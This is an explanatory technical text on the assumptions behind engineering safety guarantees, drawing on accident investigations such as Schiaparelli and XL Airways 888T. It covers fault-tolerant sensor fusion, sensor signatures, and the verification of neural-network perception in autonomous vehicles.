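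Engineers had specified that the software should not use the sensors until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres, but this rule never reached the written software requirements. The program therefore stored the false contact when the legs unfolded. About a minute later, at 40 metres, it checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position. The jolt had ended by then, so every sensor passed, and the program acted on the stored contact. With its engines off, the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. The sensors had responded to a real movement of the legs, but the software wrongly treated any pulse lasting two samples as contact with the ground.

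The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander on 19 October 2016 after the lander turned too fast for a working sensor to measure. The sensor was a gyroscope that measured the lander's rate of rotation, and the software added up these rates to track which way the lander was pointing. When the parachute opened, the lander swung back and forth about two and a half times a second, at moments exceeding the gyroscope's range. According to Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, the public version of the official inquiry's report, the gyroscope then flagged its output as saturated. While the flag was set, the software assumed a constant rotation at the highest measurable rate. Real swings in opposite directions largely cancel out, but the assumed rotation added up to an error of about 165 degrees, so the software's estimate had the lander nearly upside down.

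Lakdawalla (2016) quotes an ESA statement that the saturation lasted about one second. The engineers had believed the flag would stay set for only 15 milliseconds. At the same rate of rotation, 15 milliseconds would have produced an error of two or three degrees, and the inquiry concluded that the landing would then probably have succeeded.

The wrong angle also corrupted the altitude. The radar measured the distance r to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted it using

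altitude = r × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the axis and the vertical. When the lander hangs straight down, θ is 0 and the cosine is 1. At 165 degrees the cosine is −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres becomes an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres. A consistency check did detect a conflict between the radar and the gyroscope data. After five seconds, however, the program used the radar anyway, because landing without it was impossible, and it kept the wrong angle. The software released the parachute and, as ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* recounts, fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at 540 kilometres an hour.

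Tolker-Nielsen recommends that future landers check their data for negative computed altitudes. This check would have caught Schiaparelli's error, but it can't establish that a positive altitude is correct. An error of 60 degrees would have halved the computed altitude but still passed the check.

### The age of a reading

A reading may be accurate when the sensor takes it and wrong by the time a program uses it. For the gap to a vehicle in front, a short formula corrects for this. Let r be the measured gap, ε the largest possible sensor error, v the highest closing speed and τ the age of the data. As in the previous section, the true gap was at least r − ε when the sensor took the reading. Since then the gap has shrunk by at most vτ, so the true gap d now satisfies

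d ≥ r − ε − vτ.

With a reading of 25 metres, an error of at most 0.5 metres, a closing speed of 20 metres per second and data 0.3 seconds old, the true gap is at least

25 − 0.5 − (20 × 0.3) = 18.5 metres.

The delay adds 6 metres to the required margin, twelve times as much as the sensor error does. The earlier guarantee needs a gap of 10 metres, so the lowest acceptable reading rises from 10.5 metres to 16.5. A reading can be 0.3 seconds old without any fault in the system. The measurement might take 0.05 seconds, the filter 0.1 and the network 0.05, and the reading might then stay in memory for up to 0.1 seconds before the next one replaces it.

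The formula has its own preconditions: the error bound must hold for this target in this weather, and the closing speed must stay at or below 20 metres per second for the whole 0.3 seconds. But the program can estimate the closing speed only from earlier readings, and the driver in front may brake. If the closing speed starts at 20 metres per second and can rise by 8 metres per second every second, the gap may shrink by a further 0.36 metres (½ × 8 × 0.3²).

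The reading's age must also be right. A program can reject any reading whose time stamp is too old, but this helps only if the sensor's clock agrees with the computer's and the stamp records when the distance was measured, not when the reading was sent. Finally, the nearest vehicle must still be the one the sensor measured. If another car pulls in 8 metres ahead, the bound of 18.5 metres no longer applies to the gap to the nearest vehicle.

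Flight 2904 also received old data. At 15:32:12, the Warsaw tower gave the crew a wind from 160 degrees at 25 kilometres an hour, the same values that the weather office had sent at 15:28. That wind would have had a headwind component of about 9 knots on the runway. About a minute and a half later, as the aircraft touched down, its recorder registered the tailwind of 18 knots. The Main Commission found that the weather service's data had reached the controllers late. Correcting for that delay, as the formula does for a gap, would have required a limit on how fast the wind could change while a storm front was crossing the airport.

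## Faulty and attacked sensors: what redundancy and signatures establish

Sensors also break, and people sometimes deliberately interfere with them. The usual defence is to install several sensors and compare their readings. Mathematicians have worked out how many false readings such a comparison can tolerate, but each result has its own precondition, a limit on how many sensors are wrong at once.

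### Three altimeters

Suppose an aircraft has three altimeters, each accurate to within 20 feet when it works, and they read 1,010, 1,030 and 1,400 feet. The middle reading is a better choice than the average, about 1,147 feet, which is off by more than 20 feet whichever altimeter is working. If at most one altimeter is faulty, the middle reading either comes from a working altimeter or lies between the readings of two working ones, so it is within 20 feet of the true altitude.

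Interval fusion also tracks uncertainty. Each reading becomes a range that contains the true altitude if the altimeter works, in this case 990 to 1,030, 1,010 to 1,050, and 1,380 to 1,420. Keith Marzullo's algorithm takes n such ranges, of which at most f may be faulty. It finds every point that lies in at least n − f of the ranges and returns the smallest range that contains all these points. With three altimeters and at most one fault, a point must lie in at least two ranges, so the result is 1,010 to 1,030.

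*Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011) notes that the result always contains the true value if at most f sensors are faulty. This is because the true altitude lies in the range of every working altimeter, and at least n − f of the n altimeters work, so the true altitude is among the points that the algorithm keeps.

A plausible false reading is harder to spot. If the third altimeter reads 1,045 instead of 1,400, its range is 1,025 to 1,065, which overlaps both of the others. The algorithm now returns 1,010 to 1,050, which is no narrower than the range of a single altimeter. The guarantee still holds, but nobody can tell from these numbers whether any altimeter is faulty, or which one.

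The method fails when two of the three altimeters are faulty. If the working altimeter reads 1,010 and the faulty ones read 1,400 and 1,410, the algorithm returns 1,390 to 1,420 and discards the only correct reading. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) simulated ten sensors and found that Marzullo's algorithm performed well as long as no more than a third were faulty, which matches the worst-case guarantees earlier researchers had proved.

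### Why five sensors can tolerate two faults but not three

Five identical sensors measure the same distance and return 12, 12, 12, 7 and 7 metres. If at least two sensors work and we ignore small errors, the distance is either 12 metres, with two sensors wrong, or 7 metres, with three wrong. If engineers know that at most two can be wrong, the distance must be 12 metres. If three can be wrong, both distances remain possible, and no program can reliably choose between them because either could produce these readings.

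*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) requires N − 2q to be at least 1, where N is the number of sensors and q is the maximum number under attack. Every group of N − q sensors then includes at least one that is not under attack. With five sensors and at most two under attack, any three readings that agree closely must include a genuine one, so all three are close to a genuine reading.

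Most machines have sensors of different kinds, and counting them is then not enough. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, analysed linear systems, which follow the equations

x(t+1) = A x(t) and y(t) = C x(t) + e(t).

Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as position and speed. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, C describes how the sensors respond to the state, and y is the list of readings. The attacker controls e, whose entries can have any value for attacked sensors and are zero for the rest. The set of attacked sensors stays the same throughout.

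A system is observable if its readings over time determine its state. According to *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013), one can recover the state despite any q attacked sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed. Fawzi and colleagues express the same condition as a requirement that any two different states eventually produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

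The system must stay observable after losing any 2q sensors, rather than any q, because two different states could each explain the data with a different set of q attacked sensors. Suppose that states a and b produce different readings in only 2q sensors. An attacker can make half of those sensors match a and the other half match b, while the remaining sensors fit both. The data are then consistent with either state and q attacked sensors. Conversely, if two different states can explain the same data with q attacks each, then at most 2q sensors respond differently to the two states, and removing those sensors would make the system unobservable.

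The number of sensors alone can be a misleading guide to how many attacks a system can tolerate. Suppose a trolley rolls along a track at constant speed, and its state consists of its position and speed. With five position sensors, both can be worked out from any one sensor's readings over time, so the system stays observable after any four are removed and can tolerate two attacks. If three of the position sensors are replaced with speedometers, there are still five sensors, but the trolley's position can't be determined without the two remaining position sensors, so the system can't tolerate even one attack. If those two sensors differ by 3 metres, the speedometer readings can't be used to determine which is right.

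Fawzi and colleagues proved that the number of attacked sensors that a system can tolerate is always less than half the total, and that almost all linear systems reach the highest whole number below half. The trolley with speedometers is an exception. Such exceptions are common in engineering because a sensor may not respond at all to part of the state, as a speedometer does not respond to position. Taking more rounds of measurements can raise the limit only until there are as many rounds as there are numbers in the state.

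Finding the smallest set of attacked sensors that explains the data is also computationally hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method, but it may tolerate fewer attacks. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) points out that exact recovery is possible only without noise.

These theorems hold whatever false values the attacker chooses, but they all assume a limit on the number of false sensors. The readings cannot confirm this limit, because the same five numbers may come from two false sensors or three. Support for it has to come from knowledge of how the sensors fail and who can access them.

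### Sensors that fail together

Caps on the number of faulty sensors usually rest on the assumption that failures are rare and independent. If each of three sensors fails on one flight in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three flights in a million. If a single cause, such as careless washing, also disables two sensors together on one flight in 10,000, these multiple failures become more than thirty times as frequent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can account for most of the risk even when each sensor is very reliable.

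Careless washing disabled two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on XL Airways Germany flight 888T. The Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board. The sensors, mounted on the fuselage, have small vanes that line up with the airflow to measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. If that angle is too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The airline was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew were checking its systems, including the protections against stalling.

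Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering these sensors. *Hands across the sea*, by David and Sartorius (2011) of the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), reports that water entered two of the sensors and froze during the cruise. Both vanes stuck at nearly the same angle, about 4 degrees, which was correct at that moment. The aircraft's monitoring gave no warning. The failures matched because one cause stopped both vanes at almost the same time, during steady flight.

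Near the end of the flight, the captain let the aircraft slow down and waited for the protections to act. They never did, because the frozen sensors still indicated a safe angle. The third sensor was working and triggered the stall warning at 99 knots, but a majority vote would have rejected it because it disagreed with the other two. Relying on a single sensor doesn't solve the problem either, as the later Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed.

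Other data contradicted the two frozen vanes. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. According to the BEA findings reproduced by the aviation writer James Albright, the gap between the two weights triggered a message to check the gross weight, which the crew did not notice. The comparison worked because the weight calculated from fuel did not depend on the vanes. A fourth vane of the same design, rinsed in the same way, might have frozen too.

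The ice was only one cause of the crash. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the pilots had no specific training for such checks and improvised this one at low altitude. Airbus's manual for acceptance flights specified about 14,000 feet for the check, but the stall warning sounded below 3,000 feet. The automatic trim had also moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up, and after the stall warning the captain neither corrected this by hand nor reduced thrust for long enough.

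An attacker can create a common cause deliberately. Some attacks alter the physical signal before the sensor measures it, so the electronics work properly and encrypting the data link does not prevent the attack. For example, Shoukry and Tabuada cite earlier research showing how to corrupt the speed measurements of anti-lock brakes so that the driver loses control of the car.

Satellite navigation is similarly vulnerable because a receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of very weak radio signals. Jamming drowns these signals out, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeits that lead to a false position. Both are familiar hazards for aircraft and ships near war zones, including many that nobody meant to target. Three identical receivers on one aircraft offer little protection against spoofing, since all three may accept the same counterfeit and agree. Sensors that work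 on a different principle, such as gyroscopes and accelerometers, give more independent evidence, although their position estimates drift over time.

### When computers receive different messages

Voting also works only if every computer counts the same votes. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that one faulty computer in a group of three can keep the other two from agreeing by sending them conflicting values. Until then, engineers had generally assumed that three computers could tolerate one fault.

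Suppose computer S reads a switch on the landing gear and sends "ground" or "air" to computers 1 and 2, which then tell each other what they received. Computer 1 receives "ground" from S, but computer 2 reports receiving "air". Either S sent conflicting messages or computer 2 is misreporting, and computer 1 cannot tell which. It must act on "ground", because S may be working and a working computer's value should prevail. If S did send conflicting messages, computer 2 must act on "air" for the same reason, so the two working computers do opposite things. Lecture slides from Imperial College London present this argument with a commander and two lieutenants, following *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease.

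A fourth computer solves the problem. S sends its value to the three others, they exchange what they received, and each takes the majority. If S works, at most one of the three is faulty, so each working computer has at least two correct copies. If S is faulty, the other three all work and exchange their values correctly, so they end up with the same list and make the same decision. In general, agreement despite f such faults requires at least 3f + 1 computers. If the computers sign their messages, 2f + 1 are enough, because computer 2 can no longer pass off an altered message as one from S.

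Agreement of this kind ensures that working computers use the same value, but that value is still wrong if the switch is stuck. Computers can also disagree without any fault, as they did on a TAP Air Portugal flight landing at Copenhagen on 8 April 2022. *Serious incident to CS-TNV* (Danish Accident Investigation Board, 2024) describes how the commander of an Airbus A320 selected reverse thrust in gusty wind and then decided to abort the landing. The right engine's thrust reverser closed and the engine accelerated, but the left reverser stayed open and its engine remained at idle. The aircraft veered left off the runway at a height of about ten feet and narrowly missed obstacles before the crew regained control. They shut down the left engine and landed safely.

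Each engine has its own control computer, which receives the landing gear's state through its own electronics. According to Airbus' *Thrust Reverser Selection is a Decision to Stop*, the computer checks this state when the pilot moves the thrust lever out of reverse. If the state is "ground", the computer keeps commanding the reverser to close until it has closed. If it is "flight", the computer does not start closing the reverser. The left wheels bounced just as the commander moved the levers. A small difference in lever position or signal delay was enough for the right computer to register "ground" and the left one "flight".

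According to extracts from the Danish report in AeroInside's *TAP A320 at Copenhagen on Apr 8th 2022, reverser opened on TOGA*, investigators found no relevant hardware faults. The recorded data were too coarse to confirm the explanation firmly, and the recorder had stored only one of the two landing-gear signals. But tests of the same software reproduced the behaviour, and the investigators agreed with Airbus that the explanation was the only likely one.

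The two computers may both have been right, but at different moments. If so, neither was faulty, and a cap on the number of faulty components would not have helped. Making the computers agree on the state of the landing gear would have made such an event less likely, but they could still have acted differently if the levers moved at slightly different times. They would have needed to agree on the action, namely whether to close both reversers. Agreeing that the aircraft was in flight might have been worse, because by the same logic both reversers could have stayed open with both engines at idle.

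The design also relied on the precondition that pilots would not attempt a go-around after selecting reverse thrust. Procedures forbid this, but Airbus found the equivalent of one such go-around a month in data from 3.4 million flights. The Danish investigators recommended that aviation authorities make corrected engine software mandatory.

### What a signature on sensor data proves

A digital signature protects data on its way from the sensor to the program. The sensor holds a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to compute a signature from each reading. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the reading. The manufacturer or another authority signs a certificate that links the public key to a particular device.

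A valid signature shows that whoever signed held the private key and that nobody has altered the data since. To conclude that a particular sensor produced the data, one must also assume that the key never left the sensor, that the sensor signs only its own measurements, and that the authority issued the certificate correctly. Manufacturers protect the key with tamper-resistant chips, some of which erase it when opened.

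No chip can protect a sensor's surroundings. Suppose a lorry carries vaccines and a sealed thermometer. The signed record can prove that the thermometer stayed cold, but the driver may have packed it in ice while the vaccines warmed up. Similarly, the muddy distance sensor from the earlier sections would produce a valid signature for its reading of 40 metres. In the argument from identical readings, a signature can rule out states in which someone altered the data in transit, but not those in which the sensor measured the wrong thing.

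A signature by itself also does not show when the sensor took the reading, so an attacker can record a signed message and resend it later. To counter this, the receiver can send a fresh random number that the sensor must include in what it signs, which proves that the sensor signed after the request. Satellite navigation is harder to protect because the position depends on when a signal arrives, and delaying a signed message does not invalidate its signature.

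Photography has provided a public test of signed sensors. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard attaches a signed record of origin and editing to an image. Nikon added it to its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within days, a user named Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken, as heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports. The camera's multiple-exposure function accepted an image from another camera as a layer, and the camera put a valid signature on the result. Horshack did not have to break the cryptography, because the camera used its own key to sign data that its sensor had not measured.

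Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and later revoked all the certificates it had issued. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the credentials on the affected images no longer count as proof of origin. Honest photographers lost their proof too, because signatures on genuine photographs looked the same as those on borrowed images.

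Revocation also has to reach everyone who relies on a certificate. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a complete solution required changes to the tools that check C2PA signatures. Nikon's manual warns that a camera will keep showing a revoked certificate as valid until it connects to the company's online service.

Even without such a flaw, a signed photograph may show a staged scene or a picture on a screen. In either case, the camera would have accurately recorded the light that entered its lens. Establishing whether the scene was real takes other evidence, such as witnesses or photographs from independent cameras.

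Signatures also depend on the mathematical assumption that nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key. For the signature schemes in common use, this assumption is well tested but unproven. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, so some systems had been relying on a false precondition without anyone noticing.

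The companies did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether signatures on sensor data are affected. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027. A sensor that stays in a bridge or a power station for twenty years can adopt them only if its designers gave it a secure way to replace its signature scheme.

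## Learned perception and the data it was tested on

A rangefinder measures one quantity, and technicians can bound its error in bench tests. A camera produces millions of pixel values, which engineers use neural networks to turn into facts a controller can use, such as distances and the presence of people. Neural networks are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. A safety guarantee for a vehicle that drives by camera therefore needs a precondition about the network's output, and that is hard even to state.

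### Why "there is a pedestrian ahead" has no definition in pixels

A car with automatic emergency braking may use a neural network to check each camera image for pedestrians and a controller to brake if the network finds one. To prove the network correct, engineers would need a specification that picks out exactly the images with a pedestrian in them. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, and a passing cloud changes almost all of them without changing who is there. The pedestrian may be a child whose head shows above a parked car, or someone carrying a mattress. Nobody has a rule that covers all these cases, and if engineers had one, they could use it instead of the network.

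Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask how to specify a module that distinguishes people from other objects. They consider such specifications hard to write, and perhaps impossible for tasks that resemble the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human. In practice, people label the pedestrians in a large collection of images instead of writing a definition, and these labels define the right answer only for those images.

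Even a perfect rule about pixels would not be enough to establish whether a pedestrian is ahead, because that is a fact about the street. A life-size photograph on the back of a bus can produce the same image as a real person, and by the argument from identical readings, no rule about pixels can then tell them apart.

For a given image, verification tools can prove that no sufficiently small change to the pixels alters a neural network's output. But Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, point out that such proofs cover only a small neighbourhood of each input. The proofs also show only that the output is stable, not that it is correct.

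Because perception is so hard to specify formally, Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for example that it always keeps a minimum distance from any object. Engineers can state this requirement without referring to pixels or networks, then work backwards from it to the accuracy that the network needs.

### The loop from state to image and back

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, describe a vehicle of this kind with four equations, which repeat at every time step t:

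- image: oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ)
- estimate: ŝₜ = h(oₜ)
- action: uₜ = π(ŝₜ)
- next state: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

Here s is the true state, such as the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed, and e stands for everything else that affects the image, such as light and weather. The camera and the scene together make up g, the network is h, the controller is π, and f describes how the vehicle moves. Substituting each line into the next gives

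sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(h(g(sₜ, eₜ)))).

A poor estimate thus leads to a poor action, which changes the next state and so the next image.

Engineers know π because they wrote it, and they usually have good equations for f. They can run h on any image, but they have no specification for it. The main difficulty is g. Hsieh and colleagues see no sense in trying to prove anything mathematically about g, because nobody knows all the conditions that affect an image or exactly how they affect it.

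### Perception contracts

A perception contract avoids this difficulty by stating a bound on a perception component's error that is strong enough to prove the whole system safe. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares it to driving with an imprecise speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph, a driver can obey the speed limit by keeping the needle at least 5 mph below the limit.

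Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second and can slow by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 25 metres to stop. The network estimates the distance to the obstacle 20 times a second, so the car moves 1 metre between estimates. As soon as an estimate is 30 metres or less, the controller brakes fully until the car stops.

While the true distance is above 25 metres and no more than 26, the network makes exactly one estimate, unless the car is already braking. If this estimate is at most 4 metres too high, it cannot exceed 30, so the car brakes with more than 25 metres left and stops in time. A 5-metre error would be too large. The network could return 30.5 when the true distance is 25.5, and the car might then start braking at 24.5 metres, which is half a metre too late. With d for the true distance and d̂ for the estimate, the contract is

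d̂ ≤ d + 4 whenever 25 < d ≤ 26.

Everything so far has been proved without using any images. The remaining step is an experiment in which testers photograph obstacles at these distances in many kinds of weather and check whether the network's estimates meet the bound.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, give the general form. A contract M assigns to each true state s a set M(s) of permitted estimates, and it must meet two requirements:

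- Correctness: the system stays safe even if perception returns any permitted estimate at every step.
- Conformance: in every state and every condition considered, the network's actual estimate is a permitted one.

If the network's errors stay within the sets assumed in the proof, and the proof establishes safety for every error in those sets, the real system is safe in the conditions considered. Larger sets make the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

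Hsieh and colleagues applied this idea to a simulated electric car that had to stay within 2 metres of the centre of its lane. They divided the car's possible states into regions and fitted a formula to the network's estimates in each region, which captured any regular bias. A solver then found how far an estimate could stray from this formula before the controller might break the safety condition. In some conditions, more than 90% of the network's estimates fell within the safe distance, but in others the match was poor. Hsieh and colleagues caution that this share is not a probability of safety, because they sampled states and conditions uniformly and nobody knows how such a sample relates to real driving.

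Li and colleagues studied a simulated aircraft that locates the runway by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from touchdown. They varied the general brightness and the angle of the sun. Their algorithm fits a contract to sampled estimates and computes every position the aircraft could then reach. If some of these positions are unsafe, it removes the conditions in which perception does worst and tries again. They wanted at least 90% of estimates to conform, with a sampling error of at most 1 percentage point and 99.9% confidence. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of samples:

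n = ln(1/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500.

They used 40,000. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a set of conditions under which it could prove correctness, and 92.4% of the estimates conformed. It had removed one region where the overall brightness was nearly normal, because glare from the sun hid the runway markings from the network.

The proof requires every estimate to conform, however, and about one in thirteen did not. Hoeffding's inequality also requires the contract to be chosen before the sampling, but the algorithm fitted the contract to the same samples. Stronger evidence comes from 30 new simulated landings, in which 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates conformed. Roughly 14 estimates per landing still did not conform, yet all 30 aircraft landed safely. A single bad estimate among good ones seldom moves an aircraft far, but several in a row might, and the percentage does not show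 whether bad estimates cluster. In the conditions the algorithm had removed, 8 of 10 simulated landings failed.

The same method worked less well for a racing drone, whose perception was so sensitive that Li and colleagues lowered the target to 70%. All 20 simulated flights within the approved conditions were safe, and 19 of 20 outside them were unsafe. Li and colleagues say their results make sense only if conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples.

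Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, provide evidence that failures of conformance cause accidents. They used a contract in reverse, computing from each estimate the set of states that could have produced it and steering as if the riskiest were the true one. With perfect perception, all 54 of their simulated driving scenarios were safe. With the perception networks alone, the 9 in clear weather were safe but the 45 in fog and rain were not. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and lengthened journeys by an average of only 2.8%. In the other 12, according to the logs, the true state was at times outside the computed set, which the proof of safety assumes never happens.

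### Replacing the camera with an image model

Another approach replaces the camera with a mathematical model, usually a second network that generates the image for a given state. Since this network is a formula, a verification tool can analyze the whole loop from state to image to action. Earlier researchers used networks that vary their images according to random numbers, but no range of random numbers corresponds to a definite range of weather conditions.

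Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, tie the variation to physical quantities instead. For an emergency-braking test with colour images, they collected 13,056 frames from a driving simulator and trained a small network on some of them to generate an image of the road ahead for any distance to the obstacle and any height of the sun between 0 and 90 degrees. Although they call the network a world model, it does not predict how the state will change.

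They divided the starting distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as verified if the car stops in time from every starting distance and speed in it, whichever images the model generates.

| Image model | Verified | Crash found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, greyscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New model, colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

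The best previous verifier had left 3,868 of the greyscale cells unresolved. Nearly all of the unresolved colour cells are ones Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed. Most of the crashes would happen even with perfect perception, because the car starts too close to stop in time. In the test's equations, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so a car at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. By this arithmetic, a crash is unavoidable from nearly a third of the starting conditions.

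These results apply to the real car only if, in every state, the controller responds to each real image as it would to some image that the model can generate. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". They instead measured how closely the generated images resemble real ones, on a scale where 1 means identical structure. The new model scored 0.823 on frames not used to train it, and the earlier colour model scored 0.489.

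The model's image cannot be expected to match a real frame exactly, because for a given state only the height of the sun can change the model's image, while the 3,072 numbers in a real frame can vary in many other ways. Engineers would only need to show that the network estimates nearly the same distance from both images. But that is a claim about the network's error on real images, so they would have to test it, as they do a perception contract. The frames also came from a simulator, so nobody has yet compared the model with a real camera.

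Akinwande and colleagues used a simpler perception network than the one supplied with the test, because the supplied type takes much more computation to verify. In their comparison, the simpler network had an average error of 0.384 metres, compared with 0.166 metres for a network of the supplied type and size.

For some objects, engineers can derive the image model from geometry instead of training one. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) does this for flat objects of known shape, such as stop signs and runway markings. The laws of perspective determine where each corner appears in the image. With this model, engineers can train a network to estimate the camera's position and orientation with a certified bound on its error, even for images that were not in its training data.

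The bound has three explicit preconditions. The whole object must be visible, the real image may differ from the ideal one only by a limited amount of pixel noise, and any two camera positions that produce the same image must be within a small distance of each other. The third condition ensures that confusing two such positions causes only a small error. Engineers can check it from the geometry, but the other two depend on what is in front of the camera.

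### A bound from past errors

Engineers can also take a bound directly from a network's past errors using conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Suppose testers record the network's error on 99 images for which they know the true distance, and take the 95th smallest error, say 1.8 metres, as the bound. The error on the next image will then be at most 1.8 metres with a probability of at least 95%.

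The proof starts by ranking the new error together with the 99 old ones, from smallest to largest. If the new image is no different in kind from the old ones, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). It is within the bound exactly when its rank is 95 or lower, which has probability 95/100.

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. Suppose that one image in ten shows fog, and that the bound holds for 98% of clear images but only 68% of foggy ones. Overall coverage is then

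0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%.

If fog becomes three times as common, coverage falls to about 89%, and on a day of continuous fog it is 68%. The change could not be detected from the 99 recorded errors. Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% is an average over all images, and coverage on foggy images is still 68%.

In a control loop that makes 20 estimates a second, 95% coverage allows an average of one miss every second. Testers can instead record the largest error on each of 99 journeys and use the 95th smallest as the bound. A new journey then has a 95% probability of staying within that bound from start to finish, provided it is exchangeable with the old ones. With 99 journeys, the method can guarantee at most 99%, by using the largest recorded error as the bound, so guaranteeing very low failure rates requires far more driving.

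### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

These preconditions fail when conditions change, so one possible remedy is a detector that recognises unfamiliar images. Engineers usually have to train it on familiar images alone, since they cannot collect examples of everything else.

Suppose that drizzle makes 10% of familiar images grey and blurred, and that a failing lens makes every image grey and blurred in the same way. A detector can accept or reject such images. If the lens is failing in 1% of all images, the overall error rate is 1% if the detector accepts them and 9.9% if it rejects them. If the lens is failing in half of all images, the error rate is 50% for accepting and 5% for rejecting. The better choice depends on how often the lens fails, which cannot be determined from familiar images, however many there are.

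Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extending results from 2022, turned this kind of difficulty into theorems. A detection problem counts as learnable if some method gets as close as desired to the best detector available, given enough familiar images, whatever the unfamiliar ones turn out to be. Let α be the unknown share of unfamiliar inputs. A problem is learnable only if

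lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs.

The lens example violates this condition. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar images, and one that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar images, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is 1% or 5%. If nothing limits how closely unfamiliar inputs can resemble familiar ones, the condition can fail whenever there are two detectors to choose between, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs could both look like an image on which the detectors disagree.

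Fang also found that some of the conditions behind these results may not hold in practice, and identified practical settings where detection is learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, observe that detectors work reasonably well despite the pessimistic theory. They show that several unlearnable problems become learnable if one fixed amount of training data no longer has to be enough for every case. However, engineers may then not know in advance how much data their own case needs.

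### Learning in one place and working in another

A related question is whether a classifier, a network that sorts images into categories, will stay accurate in a new environment from which engineers have images but no labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues that splits the new error into three parts:

new error ≤ old error + D + λ.

D measures the difference between the two environments as the largest change, from one to the other, in how often any two of the available classifiers disagree. λ is the lowest total error that any single classifier achieves across both environments. Engineers can estimate D from unlabelled images, but estimating λ requires labels from the new environment.

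Under covariate shift, the labelling rule stays the same, so any given image has the same correct label in both environments. Even then, a small λ alone does not guarantee success, and neither does a small D alone. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates two theorems from 2010 in which Ben-David and colleagues showed this.

A small λ is not enough if, for example, all the labelled images show daytime and all the new ones show night. Some classifier may be accurate on both, but many classifiers that agree on daytime images disagree on night images, and daytime labels cannot show which of them are right at night. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that making the two sets of images statistically similar does not help, because it cannot supply the missing night labels.

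A small D can also mislead in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the life-size figures beside the road are all people in one town and all cardboard advertisements in another, and the images differ only in details too fine for any available classifier to use. The labelling rule is the same in both towns, and D is small because no available classifier can tell the two sets of images apart. But any classifier that labels the figures correctly in the first town will mislabel them in the second.

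A later paper, *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), describes an algorithm that can reject a new environment. It first trains a classifier on labelled data. It then measures the share of unlabelled images from the new environment for which at least one other classifier, nearly as accurate on the old data, would give a different answer. If that share exceeds ε/2, the algorithm rejects the environment. Otherwise, the trained classifier's error there is at most ε with high probability, given enough images.

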